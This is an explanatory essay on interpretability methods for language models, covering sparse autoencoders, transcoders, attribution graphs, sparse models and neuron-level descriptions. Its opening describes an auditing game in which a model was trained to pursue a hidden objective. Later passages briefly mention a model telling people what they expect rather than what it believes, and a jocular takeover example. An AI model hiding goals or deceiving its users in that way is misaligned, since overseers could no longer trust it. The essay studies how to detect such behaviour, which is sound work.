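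The most ambitious test of discovery was Anthropic's auditing game in 2025. Researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams who hadn't been told the objective tried to identify it. Latents helped to uncover it. But Marks, who worked on the game, says that semantic search, which looks through the training data for passages with a given meaning, also worked well. He concludes that the task was easier than it had seemed, and that interpretability methods of any kind beat simple alternatives less often than he had thought. Semantic search requires access to the training data, which outside auditors of commercial models usually don't have.

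Someone who replied to Marks compared SAEs to clustering methods, which are useful for a first look but likely to draw some boundaries in the wrong places. They added that once there is a hypothesis, a method that learns from labelled examples will probably give better results. Marks mostly agreed and said he had already been treating SAEs as a kind of clustering. The finest types in a cell census are useful in much the same way.

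Marks thinks only about 35 percent of interpretability's value lies in finding surprises, a smaller share than he believes Nanda would give. He hopes for more from cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect examples that isolate it. For instance, a model might tell people either what it believes or what it expects them to believe. As long as the two agree, nobody can label the examples or train a probe to tell the difference. Another reader doubted that this would happen often, since researchers could put the same effort into making better data. In Marks's own example, his team removed a known gender bias from a classifier by switching off latents, without any labels for gender. To do that, they had to find out which latents influenced the classifier's answers.

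## From features to circuits

To remove a bias by switching off latents, researchers have to know what each latent does to the output. An SAE's labels don't describe this effect, because they come from the texts that activate each latent, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) calls such descriptions "correlational rather than mechanistic". To find out what latents do, researchers look for circuits, which are sets of parts and the connections through which they produce one behaviour.

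### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argue that dictionaries have a more basic problem than missing connections. They distinguish features of the activations, which are patterns in the numbers a layer produces, from features of the model, which later layers use. A method that studies one layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, and these may be the wrong parts to connect.

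The hidden units of the OR, AND and XOR networks have the same activations, so an SAE would learn the same dictionary for all three. In Chughtai and Bushnaq's own example, ten neurons together approximate x². The output weights read a single direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The other nine are by-products, but nothing in an SAE's training favors the direction that matters. Checking the output weights is an obvious step in a network this small, but a real layer might have 40,000 neurons computing 80,000 such functions at once, with each neuron helping to compute many of them. The latents might then all look meaningful, since each would be active on inputs related to some function, yet affect the next layer in ways nobody could follow.

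An SAE's latents can also reflect structure in the data that the network doesn't use. Suppose every input (x, y) lies on an intricate curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The activations will still trace a version of the curve, and some of the SAE's latents will describe it. This may partly explain why SAEs find sensible-looking latents even in networks with random weights.

Several readers who commented on the essay thought its title went too far. One pointed out that researchers can test a feature by changing it and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Another would be happy to know which concepts a model represents, even if the model divides them up differently. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that a list of single neurons also contains all the information but divides it badly, and that the whole task is to find the right division. If researchers have to look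 at later computations to find it, the activations were not enough.

Intervention tests can eliminate bad entries in a parts list, but they don't supply better ones. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) describes SAEs trained on models of simple artificial languages. Some latents had clear meanings, but changing them did not have the intended effects. The researchers got latents with predictable effects only after they changed the SAEs' training objective.

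### A dictionary of what a layer does

Language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers use neurons to process the information at each token separately. Both kinds add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

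A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it takes in what goes into an MLP layer and has to predict what comes out. Each of its latents has a direction that it reads and a direction that it writes, so it can stand in for the layer's neurons. The connection between an earlier latent s and a later latent t is then a single number:

weight from s to t = (direction s writes) · (direction t reads)

If s writes (0.6, 0.8) and t reads (1, 0), the weight is 0.6. If t reads (0.8, −0.6), the weight is zero and s has no direct effect on t. SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed weight, because one affects the other through thousands of neurons and the effect depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives this as the main reason for using transcoders, whose fixed weights can describe a circuit's behaviour on every input.

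Transcoders also seem to find better parts than SAEs do. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tested this on a small model trained on children's stories. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. Most neurons therefore have one clear meaning and can be used to check the directions that a dictionary finds. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest dictionary direction was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE. The test favored the transcoder because the layer works exactly as a transcoder does, with the same number of units and the same limit on how many are active. Ordinary MLP layers don't work this way, and even in this test the transcoder's match was far from perfect.

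### Tracing a circuit step by step

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to explain how a model arrives at one token of output on one prompt:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder. Its latents read from the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the output of that MLP layer and of every later one. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million latents.
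2. They run the model on the prompt and replace its MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one. The patterns from the original run become constants, and so do the numbers the model uses to rescale its activations.
4. They add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output. The result matches the original model exactly on this prompt.
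5. They compute how much each latent directly influences each later one, by multiplying its activation by the connection weight. If a latent has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to another latent, it contributes 2. Because of the freezing, a latent's total input is simply the sum of these contributions.
6. They prune the result, keeping the latents and connections that contribute most to the output. This typically removes nine-tenths of the latents.
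7. They sort latents with similar roles into groups by hand.
8. They test the resulting account by changing groups of latents in the original model.

Steps 5 to 7 produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The error terms guarantee the match in step 4, so that match is not evidence that the graph is right. The evidence has to come from the interventions in step 8.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

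In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The active latents included groups for Dallas, for Texas and for capitals, a group that makes the model name a capital, and another that makes it say "Austin".

This list suggests that the model first works out the state and then its capital. But the same latents could be active if the model had memorized that the answer for Dallas is Austin, and represented Texas only because texts about Dallas often mention it. The Texas latents would then be present but unused, like the XOR information in the AND network.

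The connections support the two-step account. In the graph, Dallas activates Texas, "capital" activates the group for naming a capital, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". A shortcut also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

To test the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of latents by pushing them below zero. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but hardly affected the group for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for naming a capital and left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

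The best test was to swap Texas for California inside the model. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas latents had been a by-product, the swap should not have changed the answer in this way. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

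Connections can also show when a model uses a latent. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a latent for "green" changed the last word, but doing the same at any other token had no effect. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

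### How much of the model the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Most of the other measures come from a smaller, 18-layer model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced its MLP layers with the transcoder and included no error terms, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 percent confidence, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure. The transcoder's normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for this model and 22 percent for Haiku.

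Small errors at each step compound along a path. In one example graph, about 80 percent of the input to the important latents came from other latents or from the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. But the researchers could trace only 61 percent of the influence on the output back to the prompt. If errors supply a fifth of the input at every step, only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) of the influence is still traceable after two steps. On one disguised request for malware, nearly everything active on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph did not show why the model refused.

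Pruning makes the graphs readable but less complete. On one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes accounted for 87 percent of the important inputs, while graphs with 55 and 27 nodes accounted for 70 and 58 percent. The diagrams in the case studies are simpler still. They leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, so Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much the diagrams cover.

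The graphs are moderately good at predicting the effects of interventions. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first latent in the real model. The predicted and real effects point in similar directions one layer after a change, but diverge increasingly in later layers. The published tests are also quite easy to pass. The researchers usually changed whole groups of latents at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Their method of intervening also makes some effects on other latents match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

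### What frozen attention hides

After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt", since the attention patterns are frozen. The same problem makes the graphs nearly useless for some multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter from option B but not how it had picked that option.

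As a remedy, Ameisen and colleagues suggested dividing the credit for attention among pairs of latents, one from each token, because how much one token attends to another depends on products of what is active at the two. With an average of 235 active latents per token, two tokens can have up to 55,000 pairs. In July 2025, several of the same researchers and their colleagues at Anthropic added such pairs to the graphs, which at least lets them investigate why the model attended to a word.

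The graphs also leave out inactive latents, though these can matter. Haiku has latents for declining to answer, and latents for familiar people suppress them. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the latents for declining are inactive. The researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

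### Shortcuts that the transcoder adds

A transcoder can also produce the right output by a different route from the model's. Suppose the model computes "Texas" from "Dallas" in one layer and uses it to compute "Austin" in a later one. A faithful transcoder would need an active latent for each step. But a cross-layer latent can write to both layers, so a single early latent for Dallas could supply both results at a lower sparsity penalty. The graph would then show one step instead of the model's two.

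*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) examines a toy model that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoders misrepresented that method by replacing chains of several steps with sums of single steps, which the usual sparsity penalties favoured. The researchers also found early signs of the problem in real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour.

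In the Dallas example, the bias is unlikely to have produced the Texas step, because it removes intermediate steps. The swap to California supports that step independently. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a cross-layer transcoder might add this kind of connection.

Ordinary transcoders, which use one per layer, avoid this problem, but their graphs have longer paths and trace less of the output back to the prompt. On the prompt for which the cross-layer graph scored 61 percent, the ordinary one scored 37 percent. The longer paths sometimes contain real information. On an analogy about capitals, ordinary transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph had merged.

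### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Circuits can also be built from SAE latents, without transcoders. Marks and colleagues did this in 2024 and called the results sparse feature circuits. They estimated how much switching off each latent would change the output, kept the latents with large effects and worked out which ones influenced which. As in attribution graphs, error terms represent whatever the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

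The researchers used this method to remove gender bias from their classifier, which tells professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers read through the latents in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. On test data with men and women in both professions, accuracy rose from about 62 to 88 percent. After some retraining it reached 93 percent, about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data.

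The main objection is that the task was too easy. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later worked about as well. The latents that mattered were largely about particular words, which a person could have listed without looking inside the model. The method might still be useful for a cue that isn't tied to a few words. The repair also made little use of the connections between latents. The researchers needed to know what each latent was about and how strongly it affected the output, so they were using an annotated parts list more than a circuit.

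### Models trained to have few connections

Another approach is to train a model whose own wiring is simple enough to understand. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, which left each neuron with few connections. The researchers could then cut the model down to the small set of parts it needs for a given task.

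One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In an early layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. Later, an attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

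Studying a sparse model directly avoids many worries about faithfulness, because the circuit consists of the model's own weights, not those of a replacement model. The main objection is that sparse models take, by the researchers' estimate, 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Understanding a sparse model also doesn't explain any model that people already use.

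A small circuit for one task may not reveal everything its weights do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for a description of each weight that holds for all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they tested the rule by keeping the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this restored most of the lost performance and keeping the weight everywhere else restored little. Rules that applied to more than half of all tokens did not count.

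Rules describing when a weight matters passed repeated tests on new text for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao's sparse model, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70M, an ordinary language model. On the text used to write the rules, the figures were 37 and 12 percent, so many of the rules that seemed to work for Pythia fit that text by chance. The sparse model is easier to describe, but most of its nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes.

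The same study describes a newer sparse model that Drori trained in 2026 with an ordinary dense output layer. The model recovers more of the performance lost to sparsity, but only 9.6 percent of its nonzero weights passed the test.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina limited active neurons instead of weights in their model of children's stories, and they also found small circuits. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 neurons switched off, it still reached 95 percent of that probability. For 14 of 15 other predictions, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reach the same threshold, and the median circuit had 12. The model has other routes to "eat", though, because the word kept a fifth of its original probability when only those 11 neurons were switched off.

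### Taking the weights apart

As a remedy, Chughtai and Bushnaq prefer to look for parts in the weights of an ordinary model. Individual weights rarely have a clear role, but a layer's weights can be a sum of simpler pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction.

Suppose a layer doubles each of two inputs, so that y1 = 2x1 and y2 = 2x2. We could treat the two weights as the parts. We could also divide the layer into a piece A, which adds x1 + x2 to both outputs, and a piece B, which adds x1 − x2 to y1 and subtracts it from y2. Both divisions produce the same outputs. If the two inputs are always either equal or opposite, the second division is simpler, because each pair of inputs needs only one piece, while the first division always needs both weights. For example, B contributes nothing for (3, 3), and A contributes nothing for (3, −3).

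Braun and colleagues introduced a method for finding such pieces in 2025. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that this method took too much computing and was too sensitive to its settings to be practical, and introduces a replacement that needs less computing. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used a further version to take apart a complete language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They require the pieces to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible to be necessary on any input. Removing the unnecessary pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not spoil the output.

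The last requirement prevents pieces from being judged unnecessary just because their effects cancel out. If two pieces add 5 and −5 to the same number, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. A test that only removes all the supposedly unnecessary pieces at once would miss them. The 2025 method tested random combinations, while the newer one searches for the combination that does the most damage. The researchers found that this noticeably changed which pieces counted as necessary, and they now doubt some of the circuits that other methods have found.

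The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents, less prone to splitting, and gave a better balance between accuracy and sparsity. The method also works on attention layers, where Bushnaq and colleagues found that one piece responding to some forms of "to be" combines with another to detect phrases such as "it is". These pieces spread across several attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, so studying one head at a time would have missed them. To test their understanding further, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

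The method has been used only on small models so far, and a decomposition can still depend on the data. If the inputs to the doubling layer were always (3, 0) or (0, 3), the two original weights would be the simpler parts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also suspect that the pieces may partly reflect what the training procedure rewards. And we can't learn what a model is about from its weights alone. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's essay observed that even if we knew everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B, we couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B are.

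### From one prompt to an algorithm

An attribution graph explains a model's behaviour on one prompt, and the same behaviour on another prompt may involve different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Each latent for saying "during" covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders made the latents more specific.

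The fixed weights between latents should in principle give one wiring diagram that covers every prompt. But millions of latents share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them by accident, even if they are never active together. Like the worm's connectome, the diagram includes connections that seem to have no effect. Emphasizing pairs that are often active together removes many of the accidental connections, but it also hides real inhibition, because two latents are never active together if one always silences the other.

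The researchers got furthest with addition, where they could check all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku follows several paths at once. One path looks up the last digits, 6 and 9, and finds that their sum ends in 5. Others estimate that the answer is around 92. Together, these results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. The same kinds of connection appear across the other problems, so this description is close to a general statement of the algorithm.

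The model needs the lookup step because no single latent can detect every sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. A latent's input from the numbers is p(first number) + q(second number), and the latent is active if this is above zero. A latent that detected every sum of 5 would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both be positive. The same four terms make up the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those inputs would also be positive, and the latent would be active for a sum that isn't 5. A network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR for a similar reason.

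Even here, the description is not complete enough to predict the result of every intervention. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98. That would make sense if it had looked up 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91.

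## Neurons themselves as the parts list

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and weight decompositions replace a model's neurons with other parts that researchers hope will be easier to name. But the neurons are already a complete parts list that lacks only descriptions, and anyone with the weights can look up every connection and its strength.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now describe most neurons in today's language models. The essay attracted a lot of attention because he had helped convince the field of the opposite. If he is right, we can ask whether describing every neuron would amount to understanding the model.

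### Two poles for each neuron

In most recent language models, each neuron has a gate. It reads the vector x in the residual stream with two separate lists of weights and combines the results:

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

activation = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. Its output is close to zero when g is well below zero and close to g when g is well above zero. If g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u = 2 and about −5.7 when u = −2. If g = −3 and u = 2, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.3.

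The neuron then multiplies its output direction, a third list of weights, by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A positive activation adds the output direction, and a negative one subtracts it. Each sign is a pole of the neuron, and Cammarata counts the poles separately.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a good reason for this. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u, which equals

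[(u + g)² − (u − g)²] / 4

A large positive activation requires a large u + g, and a large negative one requires u − g to be far from zero. The two poles therefore respond to different directions in the residual stream, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, which are almost perpendicular. But counting the poles separately makes a good result easier to get, because a neuron with one function for each sign counts as two clean poles.

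### The cat, the car and the V shape

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata was one of the researchers who made it famous in 2020. The usual view was that the neuron had come to respond to both by chance. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that, as far as anyone could tell, it was not responding to something cats and cars share.

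Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also fires for V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction.

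An imaginative person can find something in common among almost any set of pictures, so the cats and cars alone would not be much evidence that the neuron detects V shapes. The flames and pool tables are better evidence, because nobody who thought the neuron detected cats and cars would have predicted them. But AISafety.info's description also includes cats' legs, which have no obvious connection to a V.

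Cammarata has a similar objection to the circuit that first suggested superposition. In 2019 he and his colleague Chris Olah found that a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They assumed the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some scrambled-looking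 web addresses. When he decoded the addresses, he found "pr" words.

Under superposition, features would share a neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one of the neuron's uses would not help anyone guess the others. If Cammarata is right, the uses are related, and a researcher can find out how with enough effort.

He also has experimental evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When he trained a version with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed the most unrelated features. Instead, they represented broader categories, with a single neuron covering many kinds of car, for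 example.

The age of the design may also explain a result that seems to contradict him. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* studied AlexNet, an image network even older than InceptionV1, and found that the main directions in which AlexNet's activations vary gave more complete and understandable explanations than its most important neurons did.

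But superposition does happen under some conditions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate the wide layer of specialized neurons in their model of children's stories, and the compression produced superposition. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect both outcomes. It assumes that the things a network has to represent are sparse and distinct, and that activations can't be negative. The best code then gives each thing its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads each thing over several.

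Cammarata's small networks may have avoided this because they could learn coarser concepts. A layer that has to reproduce a larger layer's output can't simplify this way. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so it's hard to say which case is closer to one. The answer may also differ between layers of the same model. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a 2023 study of seven language models, found superposition in the early layers but what seemed to be dedicated neurons in the middle ones.

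### From 1.7 percent to 90

Cammarata's main figures come from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90 percent of its poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and that about 7 percent have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand the other 2 to 4 percent. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

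The two figures measure different things. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the older one means that 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons had a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. A neuron could have one clear function and still fail this test. If its activation is 10 on 1 percent of tokens and varies around zero on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1, the strong firings and the weak activity each contribute exactly half of the variance. An explanation that predicted the strong firings perfectly, but nothing else, would then capture only half of the variance and narrowly fail.

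The new audit concentrates on strong activations, counts poles instead of neurons, and examines a much newer model. For a closer comparison, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with current AI tools. He now thinks about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons in that model have one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The model's age therefore can't account for most of the jump. Better tools and a more lenient standard must explain the rest, but we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

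Cammarata admits that the 90 percent figure depends on how weak an activation one is willing to consider and on what counts as one thing. The Titanic neuron, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He included a single score only because early readers of the essay wanted a rough number.

### What happens when the weak activations are gone

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable if the model hardly depends on them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token.

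For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8 percent of the activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 percent. This is a small increase given how much activity was removed, though the average could hide large increases on a few hard tokens.

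To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output. They call this small circuit a subcircuit. A neuron takes part in different subcircuits on different texts, so they grouped each neuron's subcircuits into clusters called modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. As in a cell census, the number of modes must depend partly on how different clusters have to be to count as separate.

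Tracing a neuron's effects matters because a neuron can be easy to interpret but have little influence on the network's performance. In 2018, DeepMind researchers deleted the easily interpreted neurons, such as those that responded to cats, from an image network. The network's performance hardly changed, according to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018).

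AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model had to judge from the description whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It could tell such passages from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers switched the neuron off and used these predictions in its place, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired.
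- A language model wrote new text to activate the neuron. Some of this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest of these to pass. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so even a vague label such as "places in the American West" would do well. The replacement test is much harder to pass with a vague label, because the model has to work with the predicted values.

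Tigges and colleagues also include baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. This control is important because some texts will activate any direction in activation space more strongly than others do, and an AI agent may be able to describe those texts too. If random directions did as well as neurons, there would be no particular reason to treat neurons as the model's parts.

### Transcoders that rediscover neurons

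Shabalin and Piotrowski found separate evidence that neurons are special by studying transcoders, which are trained without information about which neurons a layer contains. In 13 published transcoders, many latents still each read from and wrote to nearly the same directions as a single neuron. These "neuron features" were rare in the early layers, but in the late layers they accounted for more than half of all latent activity in most of the models.

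Neurons also help with the instability of sparse dictionaries, which learn different latents from different random starts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes more than once and looked for latents that recurred. In the smallest, with about 32,000 latents, 94 percent of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with about 9 percent of the other latents. With a million latents, the figures were 91 percent and about 1 percent.

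The researchers suggest that neuron features may be the only consistent structure that transcoders learn from the layer. That is doubtful for large dictionaries, because about half of the latents that reappeared in their million-latent dictionary were not neuron features.

They also compared transcoders with the layer's own neurons, keeping only the strongest activations and adding a small learned correction. The neurons were worse at reconstructing the layer's output but better at preserving the model's predictions. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs may therefore have little effect on what the model does.

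Transcoder latents were much better than neurons at detecting very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for the latent or neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the phrase. The text did for 76 percent of the phrases when they used latents, but for almost none when they used neurons. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20 percent. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as latents at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still treats features as a more general unit than neurons, and the phrases that neurons failed to detect are a good argument for that view.

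### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds "John" in two unrelated cases. One is a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and the other is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

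They used the J-lens to read a neuron's output. This technique reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). It measures how small changes at one layer would affect what comes later, then averages the results over many tokens. Some tokens give noisy measurements that distort the average, so the readings are imperfect.

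In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1 percent of the time or less. This does not mean that each neuron has only one job. The "John" neuron doesn't count as contributing two concepts because it contributes the same name both times, but someone who saw only that it was active could not tell whether the subject was the Bible or passwords. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them, which makes it easier to compare neurons in different parts of the model.

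Facts are harder to locate. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable. A list could therefore describe every neuron correctly and have no entry for the fact itself. To explain how the model recalls the fact, we need to know how the neurons' contributions combine.

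In practical tests, neurons have much the same weakness as SAE latents. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

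### Harmless neurons in harmful combinations

Neel Nanda thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. His criticism is a fair one to make of the 90 percent figure, which depends on someone's judgement of what belongs together. It is weaker against the replacement test, because an overly loose description should predict poorly.

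Looking at a neuron's connections can sometimes settle what it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have several unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fires when the next word is "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. The "John" neuron makes sense once we see what it adds to the output, and the case against the car circuit depends on what later neurons take as input. In each example, a list based on the texts that activate the neurons would have been misleading without information about connections, so the best evidence that neurons are good parts comes from connections that the parts list leaves out.

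Nanda also objects that even perfect descriptions of individual neurons could miss what neurons do in combination. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The small AND network has the same problem, because the descriptions of its two hidden units don't cover what happens when both are active. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody could check every pair, let alone every larger combination.

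If we know the connections, we don't have to check every combination of neurons. A combination matters only if some later part of the model responds to it, and the weights show which parts could. For example, a single later neuron that fired for pointed objects with socks would have its own entry in the parts list, and its subcircuit would lead back to both. A harmful combination would be easier to miss if the response were spread over thousands of later neurons that each contribute a little, as facts seem to be, because each subcircuit might look harmless.

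The number of neurons involved therefore matters a great deal, and it grows with model size. Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models from several developers. It set the same limit on the rise in loss, 2.9 percent, and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
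|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models used a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in use still rose about twentyfold.

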